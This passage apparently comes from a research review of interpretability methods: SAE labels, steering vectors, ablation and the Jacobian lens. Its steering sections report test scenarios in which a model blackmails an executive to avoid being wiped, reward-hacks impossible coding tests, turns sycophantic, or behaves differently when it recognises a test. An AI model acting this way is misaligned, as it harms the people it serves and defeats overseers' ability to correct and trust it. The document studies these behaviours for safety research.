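SAEs have also done better since. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled SAE features by matching their activity to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features labelled this way steered almost as well as LoRA did in the original study, though not as well as prompting. However, their method discards features that seem unlikely to steer well, then keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags. The result therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for a particular concept.

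In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether SAEs are worth training for these tasks. They stored 26 million activations with the surrounding text, then had an AI agent search them for examples of a concept and compute a difference-in-means vector. On ten AxBench concepts, this method beat an SAE at detection and scored about ten times as high at steering. It also beat an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, by 0.10 in AUROC on the hard negatives. Ten concepts is a small sample, but the result suggests that a researcher who already knows what to look for may not need an SAE. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better used to discover concepts nobody thought to look for.

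### When labels come from the top examples

Each concept in AxBench is the label of an SAE feature, so the score of 0.695 also measures how well features detect the concepts in their labels. Using labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept raised the score to 0.917. The SAEs often had a good feature for the concept under a different label.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked at features in Llama 3.1 8B that a language model had labelled from texts that activate them. One labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When they suppressed it and had Llama complete a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to stand for the letters "coff". A feature for Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards responded to exposure in photography.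 A feature labelled as about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Top examples produce such labels because they often leave out a feature's rarer meanings. Suppose a feature responds equally to "coffee" and "coffin", and "coffee" is 50 times as common. A sample of 20 texts that activate the feature will not include "coffin" about two times in three, since (50/51)²⁰ ≈ 0.67. The label "coffee" then fits every example. The language model that writes the label also isn't given texts about coffee that fail to activate the feature. For example, a feature labelled as about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", didn't respond to the word "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison".

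Labels can also suggest distinctions that don't exist. One layer had five coffee features, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how strongly each feature responded. The matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

The study's cases were chosen by hand, so they don't show how common bad labels are. Some labels matched their features well. Another coffee feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying a feature for regret and sadness made the model's answers sadder. But a reader can't tell from the labels alone which ones are accurate.

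The scan of natural documents for the emotion vectors has a similar weakness, because it also relied on the highest-scoring passages. Researchers can do better by sampling passages from the whole range of scores, so that they also see weak responses and texts that contain the concept but score low. They can also write near misses like "coffin" themselves.

### Information the model may not use

A vector could pass all of these tests even if the model never used it. In the toy model with three-number activations, desperate texts average (3, 2, 1) and neutral texts average (1, 0, 0), and the vector (2, 2, 1) separates them easily. Suppose the next layer multiplies the three numbers by 1, −2 and 2 and adds the results. The sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 for the desperate average and also 1 for the neutral one, so the difference between the two averages doesn't affect the layer's output.

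If no later layer used this difference in activations, the model would write the same reply whether or not the vector detected desperation. A second model could have the same activations at this layer but later layers that do use the difference. Every detection test at this layer would give the same result for both models, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

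## Testing whether adding the vector changes behaviour

Steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations, is the simplest way to change them. If adding a desperation vector makes a model act desperately and adding other vectors of the same length doesn't, then a push in that direction can cause the behaviour. The activations may not move in that direction when the model acts desperately without steering.

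### How to run the test

At the chosen layer and tokens, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + s × R × v / |v|,

where |v| is the length of the vector, R is the average length of activations at that layer, and s is the steering strength. Activations are much longer in some layers than in others, so a push of a fixed length could be unnoticeable in one layer and ruin the text in another. If R is 60 and s is 0.05, the push has a length of 3. The toy desperation vector (2, 2, 1) happens to have that length, so the researcher would add it unchanged. With s = −0.05, they would subtract it.

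A sound test has these parts:

1. Choose the layer, tokens and strengths on one set of prompts and report the results on another.
2. Try several strengths in both directions, as well as zero.
3. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length, and with vectors for related concepts.
4. At every strength, measure how fluent the text is and how well the model does on an unrelated task.
5. Decide in advance what counts as the behaviour, and have a judge score the outputs in random order without knowing which vector or strength produced them.
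6. Report how often steering moves individual prompts the wrong way, as well as the average effect.

Testing both adding and subtracting the vector helps to rule out general disruption. If any large change to the model's activations causes bad behaviour, both should increase it. General disruption is a harder explanation to support if one increases bad behaviour and the other reduces it.

Adding random vectors shows how much of an effect doesn't depend on the vector's direction. In Scherbakov and colleagues' jailbreak test, for example, random vectors reduced harmfulness about a third as much as the safety vectors did. As with random networks, twenty random vectors are enough for a basic significance test. Vectors for related concepts are a stricter comparison, because a model's behaviour may barely change when a random vector is added but change a lot when the added vector lies along any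 direction in which its activations often vary.

The fluency measure matters most when steering seems to prevent a behaviour. A blackmail rate of 0%, for example, could mean that steering made the model calm or that it made the model too incoherent to attempt blackmail. Anyone who recommends steering as a practical tool should also compare it with a written instruction, which did better than every concept vector on AxBench.

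### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the words "He feels" while steering it at a strength of 0.5. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and other emotion words less likely. They also asked the steered model "What just happened?" to see whether the vectors carried events from the stories used to build them. The model answered that the conversation had only just begun and didn't mention any evictions or lost jobs. This is reassuring, but the test used only one question, with one published answer per emotion.

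They then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They recorded whether "A" or "B" was the more likely next token and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

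Without steering, an activity's Elo score correlated at 0.71 with the readout of the "blissful" vector on the words describing it, and at −0.74 with the readout of the "hostile" vector. To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered on the words describing half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5 across several middle layers, and left the other half alone as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with another would win 77% of them after gaining 212 points, and 15% after losing 303.

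They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The vectors whose readouts correlated most strongly with preferences also changed preferences the most (the correlation was 0.85). This partly makes up for the lack of random vectors, because if adding any vector of that size made an activity more attractive, the effects of the 35 vectors wouldn't correlate with the readout results.

But the 35 vectors are not 35 independent tests. Emotions differ most obviously in how pleasant they are, and pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well each vector's readout predicted preferences. The whole pattern could therefore come largely from one direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. If so, "blissful" would work because it is pleasant, and "cheerful" would work about as well. To test whether bliss itself matters, one could remove the pleasantness component from the vectors and steer with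 what remains.

The steering was also very strong. When the researchers steered with "blissful" at 0.3 and asked the model to describe the fraud, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used for the preference scores, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. Some of the 212-point gain may therefore come from the model failing to identify what it was choosing. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the activity. They also measured preferences at other strengths for these two vectors, and the results are better evidence at strengths where the model still identifies the activity correctly.

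### Blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns that the company will wipe it in seven minutes and that the only executive who can stop the wipe is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognizes such scenarios as tests so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

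The reward hacking experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. In one, the model has to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. It can report that the requirement is unrealistic, or cheat by noticing that the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced and using a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

The table shows how often the model misbehaved. The first two rows use a strength of 0.05 and the last uses 0.1.

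| Test | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking, list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward hacking, all seven tasks | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

These effects are large, reverse when the vector is subtracted instead of added, and appear at a tenth of the strength used in the preference tests. However, for these tests Sofroniew and colleagues do not report results for random vectors or a measure of fluency, so other evidence is needed in place of those checks.

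That evidence is fairly good for the increases. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so neither steering of this strength nor an unpleasant emotion is enough by itself to increase it. The researchers also built "deflection" vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, and these had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail.

The decreases are less convincing. Adding the "calm", "happy" or "sad" vector, or subtracting the "desperate" vector, reduced blackmail, as one would expect if many changes to the activations disrupt the long chain of reasoning it requires. The model has to notice the affair, connect it to the wipe and write a threat. Testing random vectors would show whether the effect of the "calm" vector has anything to do with calm.

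Counting only blackmail also misses other harmful behaviour. With the "calm" vector at a strength of −0.1, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair. This isn't blackmail, since the executive has no chance to prevent the disclosure, but it is not much better. The "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it, so a test at 0.1 alone would have suggested that anger makes the model safer. The reduction apparently happened because the model exposed the affair instead of using it as leverage.

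Subtracting the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common. The model's reasoning in those transcripts was confident and showed few moral reservations. It looked quite different from the reasoning when desperation led to blackmail.

These results don't show that "desperate" is the right label for the vector. "Urgent" is one of the tokens that the vector raises most, and the scenario has a seven-minute deadline, so a vector for urgency might produce the same 72%. One could test this by making a vector from stories about urgent but cheerful situations, such as a race to finish decorating before a surprise party.

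Sofroniew and colleagues tested sycophancy using conversations in which users make unlikely claims or push back on the model's answers. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and a way to test the idea. With "loving" at 0.1, it told the user not to fear their "gift". With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. Scoring harshness separately was a good choice, because a sycophancy score alone would have made steering away from "loving" seem to have no downside.

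### Comparing steering with the real concept

A large enough push can produce behaviour that the model would never show otherwise. It is therefore useful to compare the effect of adding the vector with the effect of putting the concept in the input. The researcher takes two versions of a text, one neutral and one desperate, with activations h₀ and h₁. The amount by which the desperate version really moves the activation along the vector is

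a = (h₁ − h₀)·v / |v|.

The researcher then runs the neutral text, adds exactly this amount of the vector, and calculates

f = (effect of adding the vector) / (effect of changing the text).

Suppose the model blackmails in 20% of runs on the neutral version and 50% on the desperate one. If adding the natural amount of the vector to the neutral version raises the rate to 35%, f is 15/30, or 0.5. A value near 1 would mean the vector can account for the full effect of the text. A value near 0 would mean the desperate text changes behaviour mostly through something else, even if adding ten times as much of the vector causes blackmail every time.

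The two versions of the text must differ only in desperation, or the denominator of the ratio f will include other effects. Changing the text also affects every later token at every layer, while steering may affect only a few, so a low f does not prove that the vector is irrelevant. It is better to calculate f for several behaviours, because two changes can have the same effect on one behaviour but not on others. If the desperate text also makes the model more sympathetic and the vector makes it ruder, the vector is not a good substitute for the real concept, even if f is 1 for blackmail.

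Sofroniew and colleagues don't report this ratio, but they did measure the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and the activation just before the model's reply, on a set of neutral and emotionally challenging prompts. The averages for the 171 vectors ranged from −0.044 to 0.050. When the cosine is 0.05, the activation's component along the vector is 5% of the activation's length, so steering at 0.05 adds about as much as the highest average. Single prompts can score above the average, so the blackmail tests probably didn't push activations far outside the range that ordinary text produces. The preference tests almost certainly did, because they steered at 0.5 and across several layers.

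The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail generally had higher "desperate" readouts and lower "calm" ones before the model had written anything. This fits the steering results, but the six prompts can differ in many other ways.

### Why steering often fails

Published examples of steering tend to be the ones that worked. According to Braun, a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues found that how reliably steering works depends heavily on the behaviour and the dataset, and that some behaviours don't respond at all. Even when a vector works on average, it can have no effect on some prompts or the opposite effect on others. Tan and colleagues also found that vectors often stop working well when the prompts change.

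Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality to find out what makes steering reliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired examples used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. The differences (2, 6) and (2, −6) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the vector represents their directions poorly.

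Steering was also more reliable when the vector separated the positive examples from the negative ones more cleanly. To see why this might matter, suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, and we add the full difference between the two averages to the negative examples. The share of negative examples above the midpoint rises from 2% to 98% if the averages are four standard deviations apart, but only from 31% to 69% if they are one standard deviation apart. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

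Both measures need only the activations of the training examples, so they can be computed before steering the model. They are less informative about which layer to use. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied the choice of layer using prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". He used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. His measure is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right word at that layer.

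To steer towards a chosen answer, such as "France", Billa took the difference in means between prompts with that answer and all the others. He added this vector while the model read the other prompts and measured how much more likely the chosen answer became. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest logit lens score at any layer correlated strongly with its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For example, the score for continents was about 0.7, and steering in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.77. Concepts about whether a number is odd or even scored below 0.05, and steering with them had almost no effect.

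The prediction depends on the tasks being similar. In a more varied set of concepts, with different numbers of possible answers and different prompt formats, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Real uses of steering look more like the varied set.

Billa's measure also helped to choose the layer. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on factual answers in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15 of 26, a small neural network could recover the right answer from the activations for more than 70% of prompts in each of five families of tasks, while the logit lens recovered none. Steering worked only in later layers, where the logit lens began to recover the answers. Part of this pattern comes from depth, since both the logit lens score and the steering effect increase towards the end of the model. With depth held constant, the correlation between them across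 layers and tasks was 0.51.

Steering with the emotion vectors, by contrast, changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers, even though their readouts predicted preferences about equally well at all layers. The two findings are compatible. Steering in late layers works well for adding a word to the output, but if the model has to evaluate something first, the vector has to be added before that evaluation. A failed steering test at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

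### Does steering only make the model say certain words?

Many steering results may occur simply because the vector makes certain words more likely and the model then continues from what it has written. For example, if steering makes the model write that it is about to be destroyed, it may go on to threaten someone because such stories tend to continue that way. The vector would then have changed the behaviour only through the words, and putting the same words in the prompt would have had the same effect.

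Billa's results show that steering can work in roughly this way. When he applied the model's last step to the steering vector, the resulting score for the chosen word predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. The desired behaviour in his tests was to say a particular word, so this isn't a flaw, but success in such tests gives little evidence about whether a vector influences the model's decisions.

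The same explanation could also apply to the blackmail transcripts. With the "desperate" vector added, the model described an "existential crisis" and listed "Accept death" as one of its options before it decided to make a threat. The vector was added throughout, so the experiment can't separate its direct effect on the decision from the effect of those sentences.

Other results from Sofroniew and colleagues are harder to explain by word choice:

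- In the preference test, they steered only on the description of the activity and read the answer from the next token after an opening bracket. The model had no chance to write anything emotional first.
- In the published example of reward hacking with the "desperate" vector at 0.05, the model's reasoning shows no visible emotion. It calmly looks for a formula and cheats.
- The deflection vectors for negative emotions also raise words for the hidden emotion. But steering with them typically makes a character deny the emotion, and they had little effect on blackmail.

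The first result is the strongest because of how the experiment works, although it concerns stated preferences rather than actions. The second comes from one transcript, and the vector could have made the model more likely to use words that lead to cheating but don't sound desperate, such as "maybe" or "formula".

A direct test would swap the written reasoning between the steered and unsteered models. The researcher collects reasoning written with steering, cuts it off before the decision, and has the unsteered model continue from there. If it blackmails in 72% of runs, as the steered model did, the words are enough to explain the effect. The researcher also does the reverse, giving the steered model reasoning that the unsteered model wrote. If the rate is still well above the unsteered model's 22%, the vector is affecting the decision independently of the earlier words. For the blackmail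 results, this test would be more informative than trying more emotions.

### Different vectors can steer identically

Suppose a vector passes all of these tests. It may still not be the only direction that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can never single out one direction, because infinitely many others have the same effect. The main argument has four steps:

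1. For a small push, the change in the output is roughly proportional to the push. If o₀ is the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token, steering with v at strength s gives o₀ + sJv. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how quickly each score changes as each number in the activation changes.
2. Suppose there is a direction u that has no effect on any score, so that Ju = 0. All such directions together form the null space of J.
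3. For any number b, J(v + bu) = Jv + bJu = Jv.
4. Steering with v + bu therefore gives the same output as steering with v. Since b can be any number, infinitely many vectors do this, and comparing outputs can't tell them apart.

For example, suppose activations have three numbers and the output depends only on the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 1/√26, or about 0.20. A researcher who had the second vector might find that it resembles a concept vector for urgency, but the resemblance would mostly reflect the third number, which has no effect on the output.

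The algebra is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of J's null space, and in a language model J need not have one. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 50,000, and a column for each of the few thousand numbers in the activation. With so many more rows than columns, it is quite possible that every direction affects some token's score at least slightly.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice the output depends on few directions. They estimate 57 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, which would leave more than 90% of the space with no effect. But they base these estimates on how activations vary across 200 prompts, not on J. Llama's activations might vary along only 57 directions even if adding a vector along any of the other 4,039 would change the output.

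### Does the null space stay the same across prompts?

J is different for every prompt, because what later layers do with an activation depends on the rest of the text. Suppose that on a second prompt, the output depends on the first and third numbers instead of the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically on the first prompt, but not on the second. The only directions that never affect the output are those in the null space of J for every prompt, and in this example there are none.

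The same thing could happen in a real model. If the output depended on 57 directions for each prompt, and these were unrelated from one prompt to the next, 72 prompts would be enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the model's weights determine the null directions, so different prompts share them and adding prompts doesn't eliminate them. This is possible, but they don't measure it. Calculating J for a few hundred varied prompts and checking which directions have almost no effect on any of them would settle this for a given model.

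The argument also relies on the push being small. Models typically rescale the activation to a standard length before each part of a layer reads the residual stream. For example, the activation (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) when rescaled to length 1. A tiny push along the third number leaves the first two almost unchanged, so this direction is in the null space of a model that reads only those two. But adding (0, 0, 12) increases the length to 13, and the first two numbers fall to 0.23 and 0.31 after rescaling. A large push along a direction that has no effect in the linear approximation can therefore weaken everything else, and steering often uses large pushes.

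### Testing the argument in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For formality, politeness and humour, they calculated a difference in means at the middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. They then made a second version of this vector by adding a random vector at a right angle to it, and compared the text the models produced with each version on 100 new prompts. They scored the text from 0 to 1 using a formula based on word lists, sentence length and other features of style.

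With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between the scores for the original and altered vectors was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. Researchers usually call anything below 0.2 negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the original and altered vectors are equivalent, but there are several problems with this conclusion.

The altered vectors may have been almost the same as the originals. The procedure chooses the size of the random part so that the altered vector is about as long as the original. But adding a vector at a right angle always increases the length, so the random part must be small. If the altered vector is at most 5% longer, the random part is at most 32% as long as the original, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is at least 0.95. A revised version of the paper uses a random part of length 1 but doesn't give the length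 of the original vector. If that length were 10, the cosine similarity would be 0.995. Vectors this similar should steer alike whether or not there is a null space.

It is also unclear whether the original vector did anything. When the researchers steered with the random part alone, the scores were 96% to 102% of those from the original vector. They take this as further evidence that the vectors are equivalent. But there is no reason to expect a random direction to make text formal, polite or funny, so it is much more likely that neither it nor the original vector changed the scores much. The paper reports that formality scores with the original and altered vectors stayed within 0.023 of each other at strengths from 0 to 2, which would also happen if neither vector had any effect. Testing whether the original vector works requires comparing it with no steering, and the reported results don't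 show a clear advantage for the vector.

Two other results fit poorly with the theory. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected a high correlation between the scores from the two versions, but it ranged from −0.03 to 0.41. In the revised version, the random vector also changed Qwen's token scores about as much as the original vector did. A vector mostly in the null space would have barely changed those scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the random vector's effect to turbulence, which carries energy but doesn't push consistently in any direction. They may be right, but that would mean the outputs differ and the style score is too crude to detect the difference.

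The experiments therefore don't establish that very different vectors steer alike. Braun's comparison of seven types of prompt is better evidence, because those vectors came from real examples, pointed in distinct directions and performed similarly. Even so, researchers usually calculate a concept vector from activations, not from the outputs it produces, so the method of calculation determines its direction. The remaining uncertainty after a steering test is which part of the vector changes the behaviour.

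To test whether urgency explains the blackmail result, researchers could build a vector for urgency, split the "desperate" vector into the part that lies along it and the remainder, and steer with each separately, scaled to the same length. If the remainder still raised the blackmail rate from 22% to about 72% and the urgency part didn't, urgency would be an unlikely explanation. If only the urgency part raised the rate, the "desperate" vector would need a different name.

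## Testing whether the model itself uses the vector

Steering can push a model's activations in ways the model never does on its own. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers remove or replace the component of its activations along that direction and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Ablation

Ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along a vector v:

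h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v.

Ablating the toy desperation vector (2, 2, 1) changes the activation (2, 1, 2) to about (0.22, −0.78, 1.11) and reduces its projection onto the vector from 2.67 to 0. If a model blackmails people when desperate and stops after ablation, the blackmail probably depended on something along that vector.

Ablation sets the projection to zero, which may not be its neutral value. In the toy model, the average activation on neutral text is (1, 0, 0), which has a projection of 0.67. Ablation therefore makes the activation less "desperate" than ordinary text, much like steering away from desperation. Setting the projection to the neutral average of 0.67 is safer and gives (0.67, −0.33, 1.33).

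Random directions are also a weaker control here than in steering tests. In 2,880 dimensions, a random direction typically carries about 1/2,880 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control removes an unrelated direction along which activations vary as much as along v.

Ablating a direction can also have little effect even when the model uses it, because later layers may recompute the concept from the rest of the activation or from other tokens. Researchers therefore often ablate the direction at every token across a range of layers.

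### Swapping one concept for another

Swapping one concept for another is a more specific test than ablation because it lets researchers predict a particular new answer. With ablation, they can usually predict only that the model will do worse at something, which many kinds of damage can cause.

A model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" may first work out that the country is France, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then recall the capital. If so, replacing the model's representation of France with its representation of Japan should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo, a change that random damage to the model would hardly ever produce.

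To do this, the researcher needs a vector for each country and has to work out how much of each the activation contains. Suppose the France vector is (1, 0, 0), the Japan vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3.3, 0.4, 2). Then

(3.3, 0.4, 2) = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2).

The activation's coordinates are 3 for France and 0.5 for Japan. Swapping them gives

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2.3, 2.4, 2).

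The third number, which might encode that the question is about a capital, stays the same. Simple projections would be misleading here. The activation's projection on the Japan vector is 2.3, mostly because the two country vectors overlap.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a large set of such swaps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer. It needs no example texts for the concept. For layer ℓ, they calculate

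J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

J(ℓ) is a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards. The Jacobian measures how much each number in the last layer's activation at token t′ changes when each number in layer ℓ's activation at token t changes slightly. The method reads an activation by multiplying it by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If J(ℓ) left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

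Averaging over prompts separates a concept from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. Suppose a small push along a direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in each of ten prompts. It also raises "Paris" by 4 in the one prompt that asks for a capital, and "French" by 4 in the one that asks for a language. The direction would seem to stand for the answer in either of those two prompts. The push raises "France" by an average of 2 over all ten prompts, and the other two words by 0.4 each.

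The J-lens often shows words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the vector for the unstated intermediate step with that of a random alternative of the same type produced the alternative's answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

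A swap could also work because the "spider" vector already partly encodes "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate step or the answer, starting at different layers. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

They also made the same swap in prompts that ask for different facts, such as the capital, language and continent of France. If the model uses one representation of the country for many purposes, a single swap should change all the answers. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, animals, months and number words, and in 101 when they doubled its size. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the J-lens vectors for them may be poor.

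### The same readout with and without an effect

Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. When they swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

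A vector's readout can therefore be equally strong in two tasks even if the model uses the vector in only one. The model clearly represented the language in both tasks, so it must have used a different representation of the language to continue the text. Similarly, if an ablation stops a model from describing its desperation, desperation may still affect what the model does.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested vectors made by averaging, as most concept vectors are. For each unspoken step, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the steps. They then split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-lens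 coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into those coordinates.

Most of a difference-in-means vector may therefore have little to do with how the model uses the concept in such questions. Two vectors could share the small part the model uses and differ in the rest, which is the practical concern behind the argument that steering can't identify a unique direction.

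### Ablating many concepts at once

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop it from giving its answer. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

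The damage was selective across the 14 tasks tested, which included the two-step questions. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions, but it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could write down intermediate results.

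This is good evidence that the J-lens vectors matter as a group, but weaker evidence about any one of them. The tasks where performance fell also tend to need longer or less constrained answers, which general damage to the model might affect more. Removing random directions is a weak control for such damage, for the reason given above. In a separate test of how models describe experiences, Gurnee and colleagues used disturbances of the same size as the ablation, and these had little effect. Size-matched disturbances would be a useful control for all the tasks.

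### Nanda's review

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind to review the study. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He finds three results especially hard to explain otherwise:

- **Rhymes.** Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight". Swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" also changed the word before it, giving "the morning light".
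- **Choices.** The model read that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and had to answer with one letter. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch", and exchanging these reversed the choice.
- **Arithmetic.** For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens in Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Vectors made from average activations had their effects at the same depths.

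Nanda considers another explanation for the two-step questions, which Anthropic's experiments count against. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" might share a general "Frenchness", which the model adds to "capital city" without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" would then change the answer by changing the shared part. But if so, swapping "Paris" should work at least as early as swapping "France", and in the experiments it didn't.

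Nanda is more doubtful about experiments in which the model writes a long response. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues ablated vectors such as "fake" and "fictional" during a test scenario, the model misbehaved more. The ablation may only have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was fake, the same problem as in the blackmail steering experiments. Nanda still expects some real effect, because without the ablation the model didn't blackmail anyone even when it hadn't mentioned being tested.

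Nanda also expects the J-lens to make many errors. Many concepts have no single token, and for those that do, averaging over ordinary text gives only a rough direction. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for readouts. Ablating an inaccurate vector leaves part of the concept behind, and pushing harder along the vector to compensate also adds more of the error. He recommends using the J-lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and repeats this in his comments on models deliberately trained to have faults.

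Nanda's replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, had mixed results. Swaps between languages worked, and the J-lens recovered the intended word from misspellings. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. These are two of the three results he found most convincing, so the evidence for them currently comes only from Anthropic's models. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs like France and Paris. If so, the "Frenchness" explanation may be right for Qwen even though it is wrong for Claude.

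### A failed replication and corrected lenses

Another replication, on two versions of GPT-2, was less successful. It compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model was about to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Using five times as much data to fit the J-lens didn't help.

This test is a little unfair, because a method for finding intermediate steps shouldn't always rank the next word first. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which it should be good at. The GPT-2 models tested are old and very small, with at most 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on them. The result is weak evidence about Claude, but it shows that the J-lens isn't better than the logit lens for every model.

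Later versions were designed to make readouts in early layers less noisy. The R-lens treats some of the model's non-linear steps as constants when calculating the Jacobian, so that fewer errors build up across layers. When one model was given a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On 30 two-step questions, ablating R-lens vectors reduced accuracy more than ablating J-lens vectors in nearly every model tested.

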